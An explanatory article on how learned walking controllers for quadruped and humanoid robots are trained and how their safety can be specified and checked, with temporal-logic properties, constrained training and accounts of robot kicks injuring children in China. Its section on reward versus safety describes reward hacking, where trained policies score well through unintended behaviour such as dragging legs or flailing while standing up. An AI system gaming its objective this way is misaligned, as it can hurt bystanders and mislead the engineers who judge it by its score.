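# Verifying learned locomotion controllers for legged robots

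## How a walking controller is trained

A legged robot moves on jointed legs instead of wheels or tracks, so it can climb stairs and step over obstacles. Four-legged robots (quadrupeds) such as ANYmal, from the Swiss company ANYbotics, and Spot, from Boston Dynamics, already inspect offshore platforms, mines and construction sites. Since 2022 companies have invested heavily in human-shaped robots (humanoids) for factories, warehouses and homes. Each robot needs a locomotion controller, the software that turns a request such as "walk forward at one metre per second" into motor commands many times a second while keeping the robot upright.

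For decades engineers wrote walking controllers by hand. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) describe the method that most developers now use instead. Engineers write a numerical measure of good walking, then run a small neural network in a simulator while an algorithm adjusts it until it scores well. Because the algorithm finds the behaviour, no document sets out what the robot should do in a given situation, which makes it difficult to decide whether the finished controller is fit for use. How difficult depends on which aspects of the behaviour training determines.

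### One control cycle

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) released a compact training set-up for ANYmal, and later projects have built on its code. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the set-up to train about the simplest controller that still walks. The controller is blind, meaning it has no camera and no map of the ground.

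On each cycle the network receives 48 numbers. Three are the commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Three give the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, which shows how the robot is leaning, and six give the trunk's linear and angular velocity. The other 36 are the angle, speed and previous cycle's target angle for each of the twelve joints, three in each leg. The network passes these inputs through two hidden layers and outputs twelve new target angles. Roboticists call this mapping from inputs to actions the policy, which here is the same as the learned controller.

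The motors do not simply move to the targets. A simpler controller at each joint, a proportional-derivative or PD controller, computes

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

where Kp and Kd are fixed gains. The first part behaves like a spring pulling the joint towards its target, the second like a damper. A leg that bears weight therefore settles short of its target, and the policy can press harder on the ground by requesting an angle that the leg will never reach. One practical consequence is that a limit on the targets is not a limit on where the joints actually go.

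Rudin and colleagues run the policy at 50 Hz, or once every 20 milliseconds, and their simulator computes the physics four times in each interval. If a front foot catches on a kerb, the blind policy has no input that describes the kerb. But on the next cycle the knee lags further behind its target than usual and the trunk begins to pitch, so the network receives different numbers and produces different targets. The network's weights, which are learned in training rather than set by hand, determine whether those targets lift the foot over the kerb or tip the robot over.

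### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. After every cycle the simulator computes a single number, the reward, that scores what just happened. The algorithm searches for the policy π with the highest expected total,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the randomness of the simulation, and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rudin and colleagues use γ = 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for about 61 per cent of its value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent.

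Their reward is a weighted sum of nine terms.

| What the term scores | Form | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed against the command | exp(−error² / 0.25) | +1 |
| Turning rate against the command | exp(−error² / 0.25) | +0.5 |
| Vertical speed of the trunk | squared | −4 |
| Rolling and pitching of the trunk | squared rate | −0.05 |
| Joint speeds and accelerations | squared | −0.001 |
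| Joint torques | squared | −0.00002 |
| Rate of change of the joint targets | squared | −0.25 |
| Collisions of knees and shanks, or of feet with vertical faces | count | −0.001 |
| Long steps | seconds each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 | +2 |

In the first row, the command is 1.0 m/s and the achieved speed is 0.8 m/s. The error is 0.2, its square is 0.04, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.16, so the term is exp(−0.16), or about 0.85. A robot that overshoots to 1.2 m/s gets the same score, as does one that holds 1.0 m/s while drifting sideways at 0.2 m/s. Perfect tracking scores 1 and standing still scores about 0.02. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the documentation of a descendant of the original software, gives the same formula as a line of code, with the 0.25 as an adjustable constant.

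The weights determine how much each term counts relative to the others. In the published table, slowing down from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s lowers the reward by about 0.15, while a shin striking a stair edge lowers it by 0.001. A policy that keeps its speed and knocks its shins will therefore outscore a more careful one unless the knocks cause further trouble, such as a stumble. None of the nine terms penalises falling directly. Instead, when the trunk hits something, the simulator ends the attempt and the policy loses the reward it would have collected afterwards. Discounting keeps that loss finite. With γ = 0.99, the future is worth at most 100 steps' reward, so a fall loses roughly as much reward as two seconds of good walking would earn. Because a fall only reduces the reward, training makes falls rare but does not rule them out.

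To improve the policy, most developers use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. The current policy first drives many simulated robots for a short time, with some randomness in its outputs so that the robots try different actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the discounted reward still to come from each state. The difference between how an action turned out and what the critic predicted is the action's advantage, A. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights so that actions with positive advantage become more probable. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

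min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A )

where "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an action has become a fifth more likely, making it likelier still brings no gain. The limit is there because the data describe what happens under the old policy and become unreliable as the new one moves away from it. After a few passes the algorithm discards the data and collects fresh ones.

Simulating many robots in parallel made this training fast. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics processor, ran each for 24 control steps (about half a second of motion), updated the policy on those 98,304 samples, and repeated this 1,500 times. The run took under 20 minutes and covered about 147 million control cycles, equivalent to 34 days of continuous walking by one robot.

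The terrain has to get harder gradually, since a robot that starts on tall stairs only falls. Rudin and colleagues used a curriculum modelled on video games, in which each simulated robot has a terrain type and a level. If the robot walks off the edge of its terrain patch, it moves up a level at the next reset. If it covers less than half the distance it was commanded to walk, it moves down. Step height increases from 5 to 20 cm and slope from 0 to 25 degrees. In simulated tests, the finished policy climbed 20 cm stairs almost every time.

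### From the simulator to the robot

A leg swinging through the air moves smoothly, and standard equations predict its motion well. When the foot lands, its velocity drops almost instantly, the ground pushes back, and different equations hold until the foot lifts or slips. Engineers call this mix of smooth motion and sudden changes hybrid dynamics. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes legged robots as highly nonlinear, hybrid and inherently unstable. Contact is also the hard part of simulating them. Early simulators treated the ground as a set of springs and dampers, so feet sank into it unless the time step was tiny. Newer ones treat contact as rigid and cap the sideways force with a friction law, but neither approach fits mud or undergrowth.

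The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a robot's behaviour in the simulator and on hardware. The gap is more dangerous for a trained controller than for a handwritten one, because a training algorithm that maximises a score in a flawed simulator will exploit the flaws.

The first obstacle for ANYmal was modelling its motors. Its joints contain springs, and signals pass through several layers of software that add delays. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained one policy with an idealised motor model and another with a detailed analytical model that they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy could take a single step without falling. They then recorded less than four minutes of leg motion and fitted a small network that predicts torque from the recent history of position errors and joint speeds.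 Its average error on held-back data was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for the idealised model. With this network in the simulator, they trained policies that let ANYmal follow joystick commands over flat ground despite repeated pushes and beat its previous speed record by 25 per cent. The network's error rose to 0.97 newton-metres on data from the trained walking policies, so it was somewhat less accurate for walking than for the kind of motion used to fit it.

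Better modelling cannot remove every error, so engineers also vary the simulator on purpose, a technique called domain randomisation. They hope the real robot will behave like one more of the simulated variants. Hwangbo and colleagues trained on 30 versions of ANYmal with link masses up to 15 per cent off and centres of mass displaced by up to 2 cm. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a random ground friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, pushed the trunk every ten seconds to change its speed by up to 1 m/s, and added noise to the sensor readings.

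According to Frey and colleagues, randomisation produces an average policy that is not optimal for any particular robot or floor. It also covers only a limited range of conditions. Ice has a friction coefficient well below 0.5, which puts it outside the range, and good results inside the range are no evidence about ice. For Rudin and colleagues, randomisation did not fully close the gap between simulation and reality. On the real ANYmal, the terrain map from the laser scanner was much worse than the simulated one, mainly at high speed, and they capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s. They sent the policy's outputs straight to the motors, without any filter or check.

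In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues extended the method to outdoor terrain. They found that reinforcement learning alone could not train a blind policy for rough ground in a reasonable time, so they trained two policies. The first, the teacher, had privileged information, which is available only in the simulator, such as the exact shape of the terrain and which feet are touching it. The second, the student, learned to reproduce the teacher's actions from a history of joint and inertial measurements, which are also available on the real robot. Only the student runs on the robot, and it has to act on a guess where the measurements leave the terrain ambiguous. Even so, two ANYmals with this controller completed four one-hour missions without a locomotion failure in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research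 agency.

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adds terrain heights, sampled from a map of the robot's surroundings, to the student policy's leg-sensor readings. Training with corrupted maps teaches the policy to rely on the leg readings when the map is wrong. The ANYmal robot walked a 2.2 km mountain loop in Switzerland without falling. It took 78 minutes, compared with a hiking planner's estimate of 76.

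Teacher-student training is no longer the obvious choice for every task. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) compared it with a single round of PPO in which only the critic receives privileged information. Teacher-student training lowered joint-position error by 6 per cent but raised trunk-orientation error by 8 per cent. It also required a second training run of the same length, so the extra stage had little benefit for that task.

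### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

None of the nine reward terms above refers to the order in which the feet land, yet Rudin and colleagues report that their policies always settled into a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together. The trot often had oddities, such as a dragging leg or a trunk that rode too high or too low. The team removed these by adjusting the reward weights until the motion met their requirements for the hardware. This approach is sensible, but although the dragging stopped appearing under the new weights, the finished controller contains no rule against it.

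Hwangbo and colleagues also obtained a trot without specifying one. When they trained for top speed, they got a gait with long, uneven airborne phases that is uncommon in animals. They suspected that it was one of several nearly optimal solutions. If so, the gait a developer gets may depend partly on chance during training.

Recovery movements arise in the same way. When Lee and colleagues' robot catches a foot on a step, it lifts that foot higher. The left front foot normally clears the ground by at most 12.9 cm, but after a catch it rises to as much as 22.5 cm. In conventional controllers, engineers program this reflex and decide what triggers it. Lee and colleagues' controller learned it in training, and the reflex also works when an obstacle strikes the middle of the shin, which a reflex triggered by foot contact would miss.

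Miki and colleagues also tested their robot by driving it straight at wooden steps. It reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, and in most of the failures up to that height it sidestepped around the step rather than falling. Above 32 cm, it hesitated to walk forward. Miki and colleagues attribute the hesitation to the high penalties that such steps had incurred in training. Both responses seem prudent in a forest, but stepping sideways when commanded to walk forward is dangerous on a narrow walkway beside a drop, and neither the command nor the reward rules it out.

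Training gives even less evidence of how a controller will behave outside the training conditions. Lee and colleagues trained only on rigid ground, but their robot coped with mud, snow and running water. It also climbed 13.4 cm steps while carrying a 10 kg load, almost a quarter of its own weight, although the simulator had never included such a load. Rudin and colleagues' policy could not climb slopes steeper than the 25 degrees used in training, though it slid down them with moderate success. Researchers learned this by testing the policies. They could not have predicted it from the reward, which scores only states that occur in the simulator. A good record in the field does not rule out failure either. Shi and colleagues later made Miki and colleagues' policy fall on flat ground with small, well-chosen disturbances.

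Developers add reward terms for the behaviour they care about. Hwangbo and colleagues found these terms harder to write for safety than for performance. They took about a week to develop a policy that gets ANYmal back on its feet after a fall, compared with two days for walking, mainly because hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts are not easy to express as costs. They revised the cost function several times.

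### Controllers that engineers write

In model predictive control (MPC), the older approach, the engineer writes down equations for the robot's motion, an objective such as following the commanded velocity with little effort, and constraints such as a limit on the sideways force at each foot. At every control step, an optimiser uses the equations to predict the next stretch of motion, finds the forces or footsteps that best meet the objective, applies the first part of that plan, and starts again from new measurements. A reviewer can read the model and constraints and ask where they hold. A trained network has no such parts to read, and Shi and colleagues note that its developers often treat it as a black box.

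The optimiser in a model-based controller must finish within milliseconds, so the model has to be simple, and it is least accurate when the feet contact the ground. Hwangbo and colleagues describe engineers spending months tuning such a controller for each new robot or manoeuvre. In their comparison on ANYmal, the average error in following the commanded speed was 0.231 m/s for the best model-based controller and 0.143 m/s for the learned one, which also used less torque.

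Practical controllers of this kind also accumulate rules that don't follow from the equations of motion. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how Spot's production software used to run dozens of predictive controllers in parallel, each with a different stepping pattern, and pick the one with the best score. The company calls such systems "intuitive, debuggable", and Spot went hundreds of hours between falls. But changing the scoring function to fix one kind of fall risked causing another. In software version 4.0, Boston Dynamics kept the model-based controller for the part of the problem it handles well and trained a policy for the stepping strategy, which is harder to program. The combination reduced falls on slick and irregular surfaces. A reviewer of this hybrid can read the constraints in the model-based layer, but the stepping strategy is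 learned.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Training methods have changed less than the robots have. According to Frey and colleagues, developers still train mostly with PPO in simulation. The policy still outputs joint targets and typically runs 50 to 200 times a second. The networks stay below about 10 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than large language models.

Quadrupeds have become much faster. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) presents a policy that controls walking entirely, with no model-based layer underneath. After an optimiser tuned the simulator's uncertain parameters to match data from the real robot, the paper reports a speed of more than 5.2 m/s, over three times the top speed of Spot's default controller. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), one policy running on the robot's own computer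 handles stairs, hurdles, gaps and stepping stones, with speed peaking momentarily at 6 m/s as the robot drops off ledges.

For humanoids, the main change is that the reward compares the robot's pose with a recording of a person, instead of comparing its speed with a command. This method is called motion tracking. Software first converts the recording to the robot's proportions. The policy then receives the next fraction of a second of the converted motion, and the reward measures how closely the robot's limbs match it. *HuMiT* (2026), a system for remote control of humanoids, adds up familiar terms of the form exp(−error / δ²) for the positions, orientations and velocities of body parts, where δ sets the tolerance. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used motion tracking to make a real humanoid sprint, spin in the air and turn cartwheels, and several later systems started from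 its method.

The amounts of data and computation used in training have grown quickly. *SONIC* (2025) released a large part of its training data, 142,220 motion sequences from 522 actors. *Holosoma-Tracker* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller for the 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid on about 850 hours of public recordings, with 262,144 simulated robots spread over 64 graphics processors. Useful work is still possible on modest hardware. Each of Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's training runs took about 25 hours on one consumer graphics card. *MimicAll* (2026) covers 4,096 body variants from 16 humanoid families with a single policy. It completed 98.3 per cent of thirty-second trials on bodies from its training set and 93.5 per cent on unfamiliar variants from the same families, so a change of body alone raised the failure rate almost fourfold.

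PPO's dominance may be ending. In July 2026 Frey and colleagues wrote that more sample-efficient algorithms had not yet proven effective for legged locomotion. By November, Cao and colleagues had trained their tracker with two such algorithms. One of them, which improves the policy through a learned model of the physics, tracked ordinary motions more closely than the PPO version while using less than 1 per cent of the computing time. But its success on motions close to the ground varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. Evidence about one trained policy may therefore not apply to another trained with the same code.

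Commercial humanoids follow the same pattern. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a January 2026 announcement, describes a 10-million-parameter network that balances the company's robot and coordinates its limbs 1,000 times a second. Figure trained the network on over 1,000 hours of human motion in more than 200,000 parallel simulations, without separate rewards for walking, turning or crouching. Figure says the network replaces 109,504 lines of C++ code, which an inspector could at least have read. The company released a four-minute film of the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that it gave no error rates or number of attempts.

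Motion tracking restores part of the missing description, because a recording specifies where the feet and hands should be at each moment, which a velocity reward does not. But it doesn't specify how the robot should recover when it departs from the recording. When someone shoves the robot, the reference motion keeps running, and how the robot returns to it again depends on whatever behaviour training happened to produce. Cao and colleagues, like Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, also end a training episode once the robot strays too far from its reference, so the policy gets almost no practice in the states that follow a serious disturbance. Cao and colleagues also switched off collisions between the pelvis and the neighbouring hip parts, because those parts overlap in the model when the hip bends deeply. Since the simulator ignores that contact, training doesn't teach the policy to avoid it. Frey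 and colleagues list the verification of such controllers as an open problem, and see a substantial gap between the movements robots can now perform and those that anyone can formally guarantee.

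## Deciding what the controller must never do

To verify a learned controller, an assessor needs a requirement that the robot's motion either meets or violates. Training does not supply one, because a reward only ranks behaviours. Someone has to write the requirements after training, for movements that nobody designed.

A safety property is a checkable statement about the motion, such as "the trunk never touches the ground". It needs an operational design domain, which lists the conditions in which the developer claims that the robot works safely. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a legged robot that should not fall over on a flat surface when walking at a steady speed between 0 and 1 m/s. The property is that the robot should not fall over, and the domain is the flat surface and the range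 of steady speeds, so a fall on a slope or during a sudden acceleration would not contradict the claim.

Formally, C is the set of failure states and Φ is a set of starting states. Φ is a valid domain if no run of a chosen length that starts in Φ enters C. A single failed run therefore refutes the claim that Φ is valid, while successful runs only make it more credible.

The domain has to be specific, because a walking robot can fail between two conditions that it handles well. Weng and colleagues pushed one robot every two seconds as it walked. It stayed up for at least 100 trials when stepping backwards at 0.2 m/s, stepping in place and walking forwards at 0.4 m/s. At 0.2 m/s forwards it fell in two trials out of five, a difference that is unlikely to be luck even with so few trials. The same robot withstood 100 trials of a 40-newton push along its direction of travel combined with 25 newtons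 from the left, but fell in five trials out of ten when the 25 newtons came from the right. A tester who tried only the ends of the speed range, or pushed from only one side, could have approved a domain that included these failures.

### Why a high reward is not evidence of safety

Rudin and colleagues' reward discourages falls but does not forbid them. We can calculate how many falls it allows using only their speed-tracking term, which is at most 1 per step, and their discount factor of 0.99.

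Suppose a cautious policy never falls but walks 0.11 m/s slower than commanded. It earns 0.95 per step, and its discounted total is 0.95 / (1 − 0.99) = 95. A bolder policy tracks the speed perfectly but has a probability p of falling at each step. Its expected total is

1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − p))

which also comes to 95 when p is about 0.00053. At 50 steps a second, that is one fall every 38 seconds. The training algorithm has no reason to prefer the policy that never falls. Adding a penalty of 100 for each fall, as much as all future walking is worth, moves the break-even point only to about one fall every 78 seconds. Larger penalties push it further, but no finite penalty turns "rarely" into "never".

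A low reward does not prove that a controller is dangerous either. A robot that stands still when told to walk scores next to nothing on the same term, yet satisfies every property that begins with "never". A useful specification must therefore also require some progress, or a controller that never moves will pass. The mismatch between reward and safety also affects the search for failures. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary, a second policy meant to make the robot fail, on the controller's reward with the sign reversed, and it did not succeed in making the robot fail.

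Some rewards have blind spots that a reader can find in the formula. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a reward from earlier work on a simulated human body:

reward = velocity term − effort − pain

The velocity term is exp(−(v − target)²) below the target speed and 1 at any speed above it, so a body moving at twice the target speed loses nothing on that term. The formula sets no top speed. Only the effort and pain terms discourage excess speed, and the original developers found the weights of those terms through an extensive search for the most human-looking gait.

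Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one reason a reward alone does not guarantee safe behaviour. The documented cases in locomotion are often mild. For example, some of Rudin and colleagues' gaits had dragging legs, and it took a person to notice them.

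A more harmful case may involve standing up after a fall. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes footage from February 2026 of a G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, losing its balance in front of a crowd. The robot thrashed its limbs on the ground and bloodied the nose of a man who had tried to catch it. Eren Chen, who shared the video and claims to work for another robot maker, Booster Robotics, blamed a policy trained to do "whatever it takes to stand up". A competitor's interpretation of a video does not establish what Unitree's reward contained, but the mechanism is plausible. A reward for getting the trunk upright quickly does not penalize swinging the feet near bystanders unless the developer adds a term for it.

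### Choosing the failure events

Weng and colleagues note that research on legged robots treats falling as the main unsafe event, although they can weigh up to 90 kg and run at almost 9 m/s. A robot that stays on its feet can still damage itself or hurt someone. For each unsafe event, the assessor has to choose a limit, decide how long a breach must last to count, and find out whether the event can be measured.

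| Event | Signal | Limit and duration to settle | Where the signal is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Tilt of the trunk and its height above the ground | How far a lean or crouch may go, and for how long | Exact in simulation; estimated on the robot |
| Trunk contact | Force on the trunk | Any touch, or only a hard one | Exact in simulation; on the robot, needs touch sensors or inference from jolts |
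| Self-collision | Gap between the robot's own parts | Contact, or a clearance that protects cables and covers | In simulation, if collisions are switched on; on the robot, computed from joint angles |
| Excess torque | Torque at each joint | A momentary peak for the gears, an average over seconds for motor heat | Exact in simulation; estimated from motor current on the robot |
| Striking a person | Distance to the nearest person and speed of the limbs | Contact, or coming too close | Only where someone has added people to the simulation or person-detecting sensors to the site |

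Even a fall is hard to define. Sensors measure tilt relative to gravity, so a robot whose trunk is parallel to a 25-degree slope is already tilted 25 degrees. A 30-degree limit, which is generous on a level floor, leaves that robot only five degrees of margin. The assessor can measure tilt relative to the slope, raise the limit, or remove steep slopes from the domain. Height is also ambiguous on stairs, where "above the ground" could mean above the lower step, the upper step or the average position of the feet.

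A torque limit needs to specify whether it applies to the torque the joint controller requests or the torque the motor delivers, since the request can exceed what the motor can deliver. Limiting the requested torque catches a policy that relies on the motor's cut-off, while a limit on delivered torque is more relevant to wear.

Checks in simulation can also miss an event altogether. If developers have switched off collisions between two parts, as Cao and colleagues did around the hips, a self-collision check that relies on the simulator's contact reports will never detect a collision between those parts, however badly they overlap. A hard impact can be over within a few milliseconds, so a check that reads the contact force once per control cycle can miss it.

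### Writing the property in a form that software can check

"The robot stays upright" is too vague for a program to check. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for exact statements about measurements over time. According to Manganaris and colleagues, every STL formula starts from comparisons μ(s) ≥ c, where μ computes a number from the robot's state s, and c is a threshold. The words "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine the comparisons, and three operators specify when a statement must hold. "Always", written □[a,b], requires a statement to hold throughout the time interval [a, b]. "Eventually", written ◇[a,b], requires it to hold at least once in that interval. "Until" requires one statement to hold up to the moment another becomes true.

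Suppose that an assessor wants the trunk of a quadruped to tilt by less than 30 degrees and to stay more than 0.35 m above the ground for ten seconds. The formula is

□[0,10] (tilt < 30°) and □[0,10] (height > 0.35 m)

A program can evaluate it on any recording, or trace, of those two signals. The result is true or false, but STL also defines a robustness score, which measures by how much the trace passes or fails. The score of a single comparison is its margin, the distance from the threshold. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score in the interval, because a single violation breaks the property, and "eventually" takes the highest.

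In one trace the tilt peaks at 24 degrees, and the trunk dips to 0.385 m. The margins are 6 degrees and 0.035 m, which have different units, so the assessor divides each by its threshold:

tilt: (30 − 24) / 30 = 0.2

height: (0.385 − 0.35) / 0.35 = 0.1

The score of the whole formula is the smaller of the two margins, 0.1. The trace passes, but it came closer to breaking the height limit than the tilt limit. If the tilt had peaked at 33 degrees, its margin would have been −0.1, and the trace would have failed regardless of the height.

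The sign of the score shows whether the trace passed, but its size depends on how the assessor normalised the margins. Suppose the robot normally carries its trunk at 0.50 m, and the assessor divides the height margin by the 0.15 m between normal height and the limit. The height margin becomes 0.035 / 0.15, or about 0.23. The same trace now scores 0.2, and tilt appears to be the tighter limit. Two controllers' scores can be compared only if the assessor normalised both in the same way.

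The score also ignores duration. A tilt of 33 degrees for a fiftieth of a second scores the same −0.1 as a tilt of 33 degrees for five seconds. Where a short lean is harmless, the formula has to allow it explicitly:

□[0,10] ◇[0,0.2] (tilt < 30°)

At every moment in the ten seconds, the tilt must be below 30 degrees or fall below it within 0.2 seconds. The same pattern can express gait faults. For example, requiring □[0,10] ◇[0,1] (left hind foot off the ground) would catch a dragging leg without anyone watching the video. With "implies", the pattern can also describe recovery, such as requiring the tilt to return below 10 degrees within two seconds whenever it exceeds 15 degrees.

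STL suits walking because so much of walking depends on timing. *Robust-Locomotion-by-Logic* (2024) makes this point about two-legged robots and gives STL formulas to an engineer-written planner that chooses when and where the feet land. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies STL to learned walking on a simulated Barkour, a quadruped from Google. It uses separate gait modes because one gait may be inefficient or even infeasible across both low and high speeds.

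The same work deals with thresholds that are unknown in advance. The engineer writes a template with blanks, such as "foot clearance is always above c", and an algorithm finds the values of c that make the template true for trajectories supplied by an expert. This is a sensible way to describe a good gait, but it is less suitable for safety limits, because the thresholds are based on what the expert's robot did. How far another robot could depart from that behaviour before it fell or hurt someone remains unknown. A limit on tilt or torque needs a physical justification, such as the angle beyond which the robot cannot recover or the gearbox maker's rating.

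### Building the limits into training

An assessor can check STL properties on any finished policy without knowing how the developer trained it, but the check only reveals violations. To reduce them, the developer can give the limits to the training algorithm, a method known as constrained reinforcement learning. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) notes that learned locomotion rarely accounts for constraints, although recent work suggests that constraints improve safety and greatly simplify reward design.

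*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives a typical formulation, for a two-legged robot called Bolt. Training maximises the usual discounted reward, but only among policies that satisfy

P[ cᵢ(s, a) > 0 ] ≤ εᵢ for every constraint i

Here cᵢ is positive whenever action a in state s breaks limit i, and εᵢ is the highest probability of violation that the engineer will tolerate. The probability is taken over the states the policy visits, with earlier ones weighted more heavily, so εᵢ is roughly the share of time steps in which the robot may break limit i.

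This constraint is much weaker than "always". With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps a second, a ten-second run may contain about five violating steps. A policy could meet the constraint in training and still fail the corresponding "always" property on every run. To ensure that no more than one run in a hundred contains any violation, ε would have to be about 0.01 / 500, or 0.00002, and training would then produce too few violations to estimate their rate well.

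One way to train under such limits is the Lagrangian method, which penalises each kind of violation and raises the penalty for as long as violations exceed the tolerance. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports that two earlier projects on walking robots produced controllers that were easier to interpret and tune than reward-based ones, because the engineer sets each limit in physical units instead of balancing weights. However, these projects' methods need specialised optimisation and a separate value network for every constraint, and training becomes less stable as constraints are added.

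*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the penalties inside the reward and adapts their weights instead of having an engineer tune them. It also warns that reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that a robot will stay upright or within its physical limits, during or after training. The hierarchical-optimisation work on whole-body control instead lets engineers set different limits for training and deployment, so they can still adjust a limit after training.

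The simplest method is constraints as terminations, which *CaT* (2024) introduced. When the simulated robot breaks a limit, the simulator may end the attempt, with a probability that depends on the violation. If the attempt ends, the policy loses its future reward, as it does after a fall, so ordinary PPO can train it to avoid violations. If good walking earns 1 per step and expected future reward is about 100, a violation with a 5 per cent chance of ending the attempt reduces expected reward by about 5, thousands of times more than Rudin and colleagues' penalty for a shin collision.

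*CaT* reports that the quadruped robot Solo-12 learned agile movement over challenging terrain under safety and style constraints, with few changes to the code and no extra computation. According to the lunar study, other teams have since used the method for camera-guided walking and for pushing objects with mobile manipulators. The Bolt project used it on a robot that is harder to balance. These results show that robots can learn demanding tasks under constraints, but they are not evidence that the limits hold in rare situations, since the method still works by penalizing violations.

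The method can also backfire, because ending an attempt penalizes the policy only if the expected remaining reward is positive. If penalties push that expected reward below zero, ending early gives a higher return, so training favors breaking the limit. The Bolt project avoids this by defining a reward that is never negative. The lunar study notes that earlier work on terminations had not examined how they interact with the reward terms, and *CaT* leaves a more principled choice of termination conditions to future work.

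Training with constraints and checking afterwards complement each other, provided that the check is independent. A policy trained with a 30-degree tilt limit may learn to lean the robot by 29 degrees when that makes it faster, so it makes sense to train with a stricter limit, say 25 degrees, and check against 30. The checking program should also compute tilt and height with its own code. If it shares a faulty height calculation with the training software, it will pass a policy that has learned to satisfy the faulty version. Neither step gives the kind of guarantee that engineers seek from barrier functions, which belong with run-time protection.

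### The June 2026 kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in the Urumqi Botanical Garden in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the stomach. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report on robot shows by the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) that includes the accident, describes a spinning kick, no hard barrier, and many children watching from close by. The boy was not seriously injured, and his parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

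The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that the exact cause of the kick was not established and identifies the robot only as "likely" a Unitree G1. Kowal's *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (2026) names the G1 without qualification and describes a pre-programmed routine, with the child apparently in the robot's range at the wrong moment. The parents complained that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster's RT en Español. Both accounts could be true, since an operator can start a stored routine by remote control while a learned policy keeps the robot balanced. But these reports do not establish who or what started the kick, whether a learned policy was running, or whether any sensor detected the boy.

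It is still possible to ask which property was missing. A robot can execute a kick cleanly without falling, hitting its own parts or overloading a joint, so every property about the robot's own body can hold while its foot strikes a child. If the controller learned by motion tracking, a faithful kick would also have scored well, because that reward takes no account of who is standing nearby. The missing property has to refer to people:

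□ (kick in progress implies distance to nearest person ≥ D)

A requirement that no one be within a distance D of the robot is violated before any contact, which leaves time to act. The harder part is choosing D. Suppose that the leg reaches 0.7 m, and that during a move the robot can advance 0.8 m and a child can run 2 m. D must then be at least 3.5 m, the sum of the three distances. These figures are illustrative, but D must account for all three.

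An earlier accident shows why the robot's own travel counts. In November 2025 a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four milk teeth. Her mother, who had watched the surveillance footage, told Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) that the girl had not moved and that the robot took two steps forward and spun with its leg raised. In the outlet's report, *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), the museum says that the operator misjudged the safe distance and made an operating error. The family repeatedly asked for the robot's run logs and an investigation report but received neither. The parties had settled by late August, according to the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) report *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), which says that local authorities also attributed the accident to staff who misjudged the distance during a rehearsal.

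A motion-tracking policy with no input showing where people are cannot learn to hold back a kick when a child steps forward. Something outside the policy then has to enforce the distance property, such as a sensor that blocks the routine, a fence, or an operator with a stop button. In Xiangyang, enforcement depended on an operator's judgement.

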